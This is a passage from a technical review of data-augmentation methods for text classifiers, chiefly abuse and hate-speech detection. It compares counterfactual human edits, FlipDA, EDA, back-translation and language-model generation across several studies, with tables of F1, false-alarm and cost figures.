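Each rewrite cost 65 cents and took about five minutes. At 8 cents a label, the same money would pay for eight newly labelled comments, so comparing the two methods by number of examples leaves out most of the difference in price.

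Editing compares better with labelling when abuse is rare. By the earlier estimate, finding one hateful tweet by labelling a random sample costs close to $29, so paying someone 65 cents to turn a harmless tweet into a hateful one would be much cheaper. In a filtered pool like Hakimi and colleagues', where about a fifth of the comments are hostile, finding a hostile one costs about 37 cents, which is less than the edit. A tweet is also much quicker to rewrite than a film review, though writing abuse may be as unpleasant as reading it.

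Even at equal numbers, the advantage on new data doesn't always appear. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa on three sets and tested it on pairs from other kinds of text:

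- 1,700 original pairs
- the same 1,700 pairs with 6,600 counterfactual edits
- 8,300 ordinary pairs

Training with the edits worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest a likely reason is that the edited set was less varied. It contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of its original.

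On one test, the classifier trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a link between negation words and the label "contradiction" that was already present in the original pairs.

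Editors who favour one kind of change could also leave the classifier unprepared for other kinds. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) tests this by training on one type of edit, such as negation, and testing on others, such as replaced or deleted words. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) summarises the result as showing that training on a narrow range of edits can hurt performance on other types of change.

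### Counterfactual edits of abusive posts

For abuse detection, the evidence on unfamiliar data is better. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the training data with human-made edits, keeping its size constant. For example, one editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The table shows BERT's macro F1.

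| Task | Familiar data, originals only | Familiar data, with edits | New data, originals only | New data, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

As with the film reviews, performance falls on familiar data and rises on new data. The rise is large for sexism and small for hate speech.

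F1 scores don't show one drawback of training with edits, which the same group examined a year later. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on HateCheck and on abusive and non-abusive posts that mention women or other groups. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck sentences about women. In each cell below, the first figure is for BERT trained on originals and the second is for BERT trained with edits.

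| Test | Macro F1 | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 0.57 / 0.65 | 16% / 37% | 64% / 33% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 0.60 / 0.65 | 36% / 43% | 44% / 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 / 0.53 | 32% / 49% | 57% / 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 / 0.88 | 24% / 8% | 35% / 13% |

In three of the four tests, the classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless posts. The increase was worst for sexism, where false alarms on real posts more than doubled. Someone who mentions being a woman, or who reports sexism, is more likely to have a post removed if a site uses such a classifier.

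The way people edited the posts probably explains this. In the sexism data, they only edited sexist posts to make them harmless, and 79% of the edits change a gender word. If an edit removes "females" from a sexist post, the pair teaches the classifier that the word is a sign of sexism. In the hate-speech data, people edited in both directions, and 55% of the edits change an emotional word, such as "hate" to "love". That fits the exception in the last row, where the classifier trained with edits correctly handled sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims". Vidgen helped to create both HateCheck and these edits, so the test may also resemble the training data more than real posts do.

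False alarms on HateCheck were highest when Sen and colleagues trained only on edits to identity words. Mixing in other kinds of edits reduced false alarms, and for hate speech it did so without lowering F1.

Edits to sentences containing an insult such as "turnip" call for the same mixture. If every harmless version replaces "turnip" with "stranger", the word still occurs only in abusive examples. Keeping it in some harmless versions, as in "Stop calling her a total turnip", encourages the classifier to use the other words too.

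### FlipDA and other automatic flips

Zhou and colleagues first ran a small test to see whether label-changing edits were worth automating. They wrote one edit by hand for each of 32 training examples, either keeping or changing the label. On three of five tasks, the label-changing edits raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, while the label-preserving edits changed it by at most 1 point. Neither kind made much difference on the other two tasks.

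FlipDA automates the label-changing edits:

1. It trains a classifier on the original examples.
2. It blanks out part of each example and has T5, a language model that fills gaps, write new text to suit either the old label or a different one.
3. It runs the classifier on all the candidates. For each new label, it considers only the candidates that the classifier assigns to that label, and keeps the one with the highest probability. If there are none, it adds nothing.
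4. It usually also keeps the best candidate for the old label, then trains the classifier again on everything.

In step 3, the candidates for a "turnip" sentence might be "total stranger", "total beginner" and "total nitwit". If the classifier puts their probabilities of being harmless at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, FlipDA stores "total stranger" as harmless and "total nitwit" as abusive, and drops "total beginner" as borderline.

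Zhou and colleagues tested FlipDA on eight difficult tasks, including answering questions and working out what a pronoun refers to, with 32 examples per task. The table shows the average score.

| Training set | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| EDA | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| EDA copies, chosen and labelled by FlipDA's classifier | – | 77.9 |
| FlipDA | 74.6 | 80.2 |

The third row is the most direct evidence here for relabelling ordinary edits automatically. Choosing among EDA's copies and labelling them with a classifier turned a loss of about two points into a gain of half a point. Most of FlipDA's further advantage must come from T5's better sentences.

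On six of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues also tested the two kinds of copy separately and together. DeBERTa averaged 74.7 without augmentation, 74.3 with only label-preserving copies, 76.7 with only flipped ones and 78.6 with both. It averaged 76.1 when the copies were treated as unlabelled text and relabelled by a standard method, so FlipDA's selection of copies seems to matter as well as its labels.

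Flipping labels in only one direction lowered accuracy. On that task, accuracy was 82.0% without augmentation, 80.9% when the program only turned "follows" into "does not follow", and 76.9% when it only did the reverse. A developer working on abuse detection would also be tempted to flip labels in one direction, since removing an insult is easier than inventing one, but a program that only made abusive posts harmless would shift the balance of the classes too.

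None of the eight tasks involves abuse. Like any method that labels text with a model, FlipDA can also repeat its classifier's mistakes. If the classifier associates a group's name with hate, FlipDA may choose praise of that group as a high-confidence example of hate speech. Song and colleagues swap groups of words for antonyms, and they also worry that some of their automatic flips fail. They use up to three differently edited versions of each text and let the classifier learn how much weight to give each, so that one failed flip does less damage.

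Failed flips are common when a program assigns the new label without checking it. In a 2023 study, Sen and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, to reverse the labels of sexist and hateful posts. They also used Polyjuice, an older program that makes general-purpose edits. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each program for each task without seeing the originals.

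| Program | Sexism edits that failed to flip | Hate-speech edits that failed to flip |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14% | 42% |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice together | about 79% | 84% |

One of Flan-T5's edits changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that men are less willing, which is still sexist. The two weaker programs typically changed only two or three words, which was often too few.

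Storing the opposite label unchecked is therefore much riskier than keeping the original one. At most 5% of the word-replacement copies that Jahan and colleagues checked by hand had wrong labels, compared with 42% of ChatGPT's hate-speech edits. Even so, when Sen and colleagues averaged results on unfamiliar data, classifiers trained on ChatGPT's edits came second only to those trained on human edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best. *CORE* (2022), which finds related film reviews and has GPT-3 edit them, also reports gains on unfamiliar text despite noisy labels, averaging 3.66 points across three collections. It attributes them to the automatic edits being more varied than human ones.

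Newer language models should fail less often than the ChatGPT of 2023. The developer can easily test this by having a second model label each edit without seeing the original sentence or the intended label, then sending the disagreements to a person. If 10% of 8,000 edits needed a human decision, that would cost $64 at Hakimi and colleagues' rate for crowdworkers.

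## What the cheap edits are still worth

Correcting labels takes a second model or a person, while EDA's edits need neither. EDA became popular because Wei and Zou reported that it raised accuracy for almost no effort. That was true of the networks Wei and Zou used in 2019, which learned each task from scratch. With pretrained models, most of the gain disappears, and an exact copy of a sentence, whose label can't flip, often helps as much as an edited one.

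### EDA's gains in 2019

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones and sorting questions by type. They used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training examples | Without EDA | With EDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% |
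| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| All available | 87.8% | 88.6% |

The gain was large only with 500 examples, where the recurrent network improved by 3.8 points and the convolutional one by 2.1. Wei and Zou also report that training with EDA on half the data gave 88.6%, slightly more than the 88.3% they got from all the data without it. Their main table lists 87.8% instead of 88.3%, so the exact margin is uncertain.

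Each of the four operations helped on its own when it changed few words. At the highest settings, which changed up to half the words, synonym replacement and deletion hurt the networks' performance, while the gains from insertion were more stable. Label flips would produce this pattern, because only replacement and deletion can remove a key word. But swapping also helped less at high settings, even though it removes no words, so losing normal word order probably matters too.

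Wei and Zou did not expect the gains to carry over to pretrained models. They cited an earlier test in which EDA made a negligible difference to ULMFiT, an early pretrained model, and expected a similar result for BERT.

### Tests with pretrained models

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested that expectation with BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on six data sets. They improved EDA by choosing synonyms of the right part of speech, and they tuned the training settings separately for each method. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, produced by the better of EDA and back-translation.

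| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All (3,900 to 8,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

These figures overstate the benefit of augmentation, because even when two methods are useless, the one that scores better will tend to look slightly helpful by chance. Even so, RoBERTa gained almost nothing, and it did significantly better without augmentation in 28% of the comparisons. BERT's gains depend heavily on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Without that task, they fall well below one point.

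Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides what the edits add. BERT had the least pretraining of the three models and gained the most. They also looked at film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but a recurrent network classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with 116 in a hundred random reviews. Many of those words had probably appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining data. The three models differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

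The edits don't always help models trained from scratch either. In *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, Wang (2022) tested a revised version of EDA on three kinds of network trained, without pretrained word vectors, to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. On average, the edits lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 58.9% with 5,000 Chinese pairs, but raised it from 73.8% to 75.9% with all 238,766. In English, they lowered it from 65.4% to 63.4% with 10,000 pairs and helped only with about 150,000 pairs or more.

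This is the opposite of Wei and Zou's result, where small training sets benefited most. Wang's likely explanation is that many edited pairs no longer match. "How do I store turnips?" and "What is the best way to store turnips?" mean the same thing. If a program replaces "store" with "shop" in the first question, the two no longer match, but the pair keeps its label. Almost any content word can be a key word in this task, unlike in a film review. Wang did not count the mislabelled pairs, so the explanation remains a guess.

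### Edited copies against plain copies

Adding copies also makes training longer. Developers usually measure training in epochs, or full passes through the training set. If a developer adds ten copies of each sentence and keeps the number of epochs the same, the network's weights get eleven times as many updates. Accuracy might then rise only because the original training run was too short.

In *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) trained BERT until it had gone 50 epochs without improving on a validation set, and tuned the learning rate before adding any augmented copies. Better training alone raised accuracy on film reviews from the 52.9% in earlier work to 60.6%, and the score for sorting spoken commands from 48.6% to 66.8%. These gains were larger than those the earlier studies had attributed to augmentation.

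The experiments also tested adding ten exact copies of each sentence. The table shows the average score over five tasks, measured by accuracy for the two-class tasks and macro F1 for the others.

| Added to the training set | 10 originals | 20 originals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| EDA copies | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| AEDA copies (punctuation only) | 50.5 | 56.2 |
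| Back-translations | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New sentences by GPT-3.5, given three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real sentences | 66.1 | 70.7 |

EDA's edited copies and exact copies scored within 0.2 points of each other, so changing the words made no measurable difference. An exact copy is always as correctly labelled as its original, so if the two work equally well, editing only adds the risk of a label flip.

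Some of EDA's original gain may have come from longer training too. According to Piedboeuf and Langlais, Wei and Zou stopped training after three epochs without improvement, which is a short wait when an epoch covers only 500 sentences. But none of these studies repeated the 2019 experiment with exact copies, and networks without pretraining may benefit from the new words themselves.

### The August 2026 benchmark

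Inoshita compared eleven augmentation methods on seven English data sets, some with very uneven classes. Four of the methods take little computation: EDA, AEDA, back-translation and EmbSMOTE. Six use a language model to write or rewrite sentences. The last, Inoshita's own VoidGen, is meant to steer a language model towards kinds of text that the training set lacks. For each method, Inoshita trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 5,000 original examples and about as many new ones, once with each of five random seeds.

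EmbSMOTE edits nothing. It works in three steps:

1. It computes a vector for each sentence.
2. It picks a point between the vectors of two sentences in the same class.
3. It adds the real training sentence from that class whose vector lies closest to the point.

The examples EmbSMOTE added are repeats of sentences already in the training set, with the labels people gave them. Only about 60% of the added sentences were distinct.

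The table shows macro F1. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Method | Film reviews, 2 classes, ratio 1.3 | Questions, 6 classes, ratio 16 | Emotions, 13 classes, ratio 16 | Emotions, 28 classes, ratio 528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| EDA | 0.877 | 0.955 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| AEDA | 0.871 | 0.954 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
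| Back-translation | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| EmbSMOTE | 0.872 | 0.958 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| The six language-model methods | 0.868–0.879 | 0.931–0.955 | 0.521–0.560 | 0.203–0.257 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on the film reviews and two other balanced data sets. All four simple editing methods beat all six language-model methods on both emotion data sets.

The first row probably overstates the benefit of augmentation. Inoshita trained every classifier for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 470 updates with the originals alone and about 940 with the new examples added. Training for six epochs on the originals might have closed part of the gap, but Inoshita did not try it. Comparisons among the augmentation methods don't have this problem because they all added about the same number of examples.

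According to Inoshita, the cheap methods lead because they preserve class structure, meaning that new examples of a class resemble the real ones. EmbSMOTE guarantees this, and light edits stay close to their originals. But a language model prompted for a comment expressing annoyance may produce one that sounds more like anger. That comment enters the training set labeled as annoyance, which is the same kind of error a bad edit causes.

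Inoshita did not have people check the labels, so the evidence that they were wrong is indirect. In plots of the sentence vectors, texts from two of the language-model methods formed clusters away from the originals. One method produced texts two to four times as long as the real ones, and greater length was associated with lower scores. The share of distinct texts had almost no relation to the score, but a wider vocabulary was associated with higher scores (a correlation of 0.51). So variety can help, and differences in length or style may explain some of what Inoshita attributes to wrong labels.

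Comparing EDA with AEDA gives a rough check on label flips, because AEDA never removes a word. AEDA scored 0.006 to 0.008 higher than EDA on all three emotion data sets, and slightly lower on questions and film reviews. On the data set with 28 emotions, EDA also scored significantly lower than EmbSMOTE, by 0.015. Losing key words could explain EDA's lower scores, but the differences are small, as the low flip rates in the earlier hand checks would suggest.

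The editing methods gained most of their advantage in classes with 20 to 250 examples. Above that, all methods did about equally well. Six of the rarest emotions, including grief and pride, had an F1 of zero with all four editing methods, while two methods that generate text occasionally reached between 0.07 and 0.33. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 15 hateful ones, which would put hate among the rarest classes. Telling hate from everything else may be easier than telling 28 emotions apart, but a developer with so few examples needs more real ones, whichever augmentation method they use.

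Inoshita's argument that a better language model wouldn't remove the disadvantage rests on weak evidence. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and replacing it with the newer Qwen3 8B in one method, CIEGAD, raised macro F1 on the 28 emotions from 0.229 to 0.281, which is no longer significantly below EmbSMOTE's 0.292. Both language models are small and far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so augmentation with a stronger model might well outperform the low-compute methods.

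### When generated text is worth its price

Language models have the clearest advantage when there are very few original examples. With 1,000 training examples of the 13 emotions, CIEGAD scored 0.200 in Inoshita's tests, compared with 0.184 for EmbSMOTE and 0.147 for AEDA. With 5,000 examples, CIEGAD scored 0.521, while the other two scored nearly 0.600. Its lead over EmbSMOTE at 1,000 examples was smaller than the typical variation between runs, but other studies suggest the same pattern.

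Cegin and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers 267,300 times to compare cheap methods with rewriting by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In ordinary fine-tuning with 5 to 20 originals per class, paraphrasing by a language model raised accuracy by 2% to 11% over the best cheap method in the cases where it was ahead. With 30 or more originals, the gain was only 0.5% to 4%, and the cheap method was ahead more often. Most comparisons for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three classifiers, showed no significant difference. Paraphrasing was significantly better in 51 and the cheap method in 25.

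Their best cheap method was word insertion, not EDA. In word insertion, BERT adds words to a sentence without changing the original ones. It came first among the cheap methods in 56% of cases, while replacing words with BERT's suggestions came first in only 18%. Wrong labels don't seem to explain the difference. In a hand check of a tenth of the copies, 95% to 97% were valid for both methods, and most of the errors were in names. Cegin and colleagues think insertion produced more variety.

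Wang and colleagues' method has a language model write a new sentence to fit between invented surrounding text. They tested it by training ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, with ten originals per class and three new examples for each. The times are averages for producing one new example.

| Added to the training set | Film reviews, accuracy | Questions, accuracy | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
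| Nothing | 52.3% | 50.8% | – |
| EDA copies | 56.8% | 53.5% | 0.02 |
| Back-translations | 60.1% | 56.5% | 3.44 |
| Language-model paraphrases | 61.1% | 58.9% | 4.93 |
| Sentences from their own method | 67.1% | 60.9% | 15.09 |
| More real examples | 65.4% | 74.3% | – |

The first row is again suspiciously low. Eight epochs on 20 reviews, in batches of eight, come to only 24 updates, and 52.3% is close to guessing. When Piedboeuf and Langlais trained BERT for long enough on 20 film reviews of the same kind, it reached 67.5% without augmentation. They used a different model and a much larger validation set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but their result casts doubt on the 15-point gain from augmentation. The ten-point lead over EDA is more convincing, because both classifiers had the same number of updates.

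New sentences don't help with every kind of label. In Piedboeuf and Langlais's tests with 20 originals, adding sentences from GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on film reviews from 67.5% to 76.1% but lowered it on ironic tweets from 61.9% to 53.6%. Irony, like much abuse, depends on what the writer means rather than on the literal meaning of the words. The irony scores are unstable, though, since even adding real tweets lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

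Word-level edits are clearly faster. At Wang and colleagues' rates, EDA would produce 8,000 new examples in less than three minutes. Their own method would take about 34 hours, unless the developer ran many requests at once. CIEGAD needed about an hour on a data-centre graphics card for each training set, while training the classifier took 13 seconds. The difference in cost is small, as the earlier prices showed.

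Generation is worth trying with up to about 20 originals per class, and it is rarely too expensive. With hundreds of originals per class, word-level edits do about as well or better and finish in minutes. Exact copies are even faster and need no dictionary, so a developer should compare EDA with them before using it.

### Ordinary posts and manipulated posts

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary posts and still miss abuse that people have disguised to get it past a filter, so a method that doesn't improve accuracy on ordinary posts could still help catch disguised abuse. Mou and Lee tested both kinds of posts, using a classifier they designed around BERT's vectors.

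On ordinary posts, Mou and Lee found that neither misspellings nor EDA copies helped at any quantity they tried. Synonyms chosen by word vectors and edits from CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software, helped only when the copies amounted to 10% of the original training set. New posts from a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model kept performance steady at every quantity. Mou and Lee suspect that EDA's random edits destroyed context. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the cause, since their hand check found almost none.

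For the second test, Mou and Lee used each of the same six methods to make 1,000 manipulated hateful posts from the test set. The table shows precision. The classifier in the middle column was trained on GPT-2's posts, CheckList edits and word-vector synonyms, but not on misspellings, WordNet synonyms or EDA copies.

| Manipulation of the test posts | No augmentation | Three methods | All six methods |
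|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Word-vector synonyms | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Misspellings | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.876 |
| EDA | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| CheckList edits | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.906 |
| New posts by GPT-2 | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.942 |

Training on all six methods raised every score, but most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviations are between 0.005 and 0.009 for the first and last columns, and Mou and Lee trained each classifier only five times. Only the gains on CheckList edits (0.012) and GPT-2's posts (0.009) stand out from that noise.

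Some of the edits contributed little, as the middle column shows. On posts edited by EDA, a classifier scored 0.888 without training on EDA copies and 0.889 with it. Misspellings are a possible exception. Leaving them out of training lowered the score on misspelled posts to 0.862, which was worse than with no augmentation, and including them raised it to 0.876.

Precision is also an odd measure for this purpose. Someone trying to evade a filter wants hateful posts to go unflagged, which lowers recall and affects precision only indirectly.

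The test is also easier than a real attack. The same programs produced the edits in training and in testing, so a classifier could do well by learning the patterns in those programs' edits. Like the translation models trained on swapped letters, it might still fail on real misspellings. People who want to evade a filter can invent spellings or code words that no augmentation program produces. A fairer test would use posts that people had disguised, or at least edits from a program not used in training.

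Mou and Lee's comparison with eight older classifiers shows that a classifier can do better than others on ordinary posts but worse on manipulated ones. The most accurate of the eight on ordinary posts, at 87.4%, ranked last on average on manipulated posts. The one that ranked first on manipulated posts was 84.9% accurate on ordinary ones. A developer who expects people to disguise their abuse therefore needs a separate test set of disguised posts.

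### Recent uses on condescending and partisan comments

Researchers still use the edits to enlarge small classes, including for harmful language subtler than insults. In October 2026, Xiang and colleagues used them to help detect condescension towards vulnerable groups in news articles. Less than 10% of their excerpts were condescending, so they made edited copies of only those. They tested BERT on 1,046 excerpts, 105 of them condescending.

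| Training set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.565 | 0.495 | 0.528 |
| Synonym replacement, 3 copies | 0.475 | 0.372 | 0.417 |
| Random deletion, 3 copies | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.433 |
| Random deletion, 9 copies | 0.103 | 1.000 | 0.187 |

Xiang and colleagues write that synonym replacement produced better results than deletion. With three copies each, synonym replacement had higher precision but slightly lower F1. Their recall differed by seven excerpts, so neither clearly beat the other. Both did much worse than no augmentation.

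With nine copies, BERT flagged almost everything. The copies had made the two classes about equally common in training, and BERT apparently applied that base rate to the test. This can't explain why recall fell with three copies, because making a class more common in training should raise its recall. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the edits removed the nuance that had made the sentences condescending. If so, the label no longer fitted many of the copies, even though it had never depended on a single word. They did not check the copies, so this is unconfirmed.

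Shovo, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Stance Detection in a Low-Resource Language*, sorted Bengali comments on public and private universities by the side they took. The comments are partisan rather than abusive, but the problem of small classes is the same. Shovo and colleagues used synonym replacement, word swaps, back-translation and paraphrasing to add 419 copies to the two smaller classes, for a total of 4,060 comments. They did not train a classifier without the copies, so their results can't show whether the copies helped.

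They also appear to have added the copies before dividing the comments into training and test sets. An edited copy of a training comment could then end up in the test set, where it would be unusually easy to classify. Developers should always divide the data first and edit only the training set.

Even with that possible advantage, the best trained classifier had a macro F1 of 91.7%, while Llama 4 Maverick, a general language model, reached 93.1% from a short instruction and no training examples. A large model costs more to run on every comment than a small classifier, so training a classifier may still be worthwhile for a busy site. But a developer with few labelled comments can now try a language model on them before making any copies.
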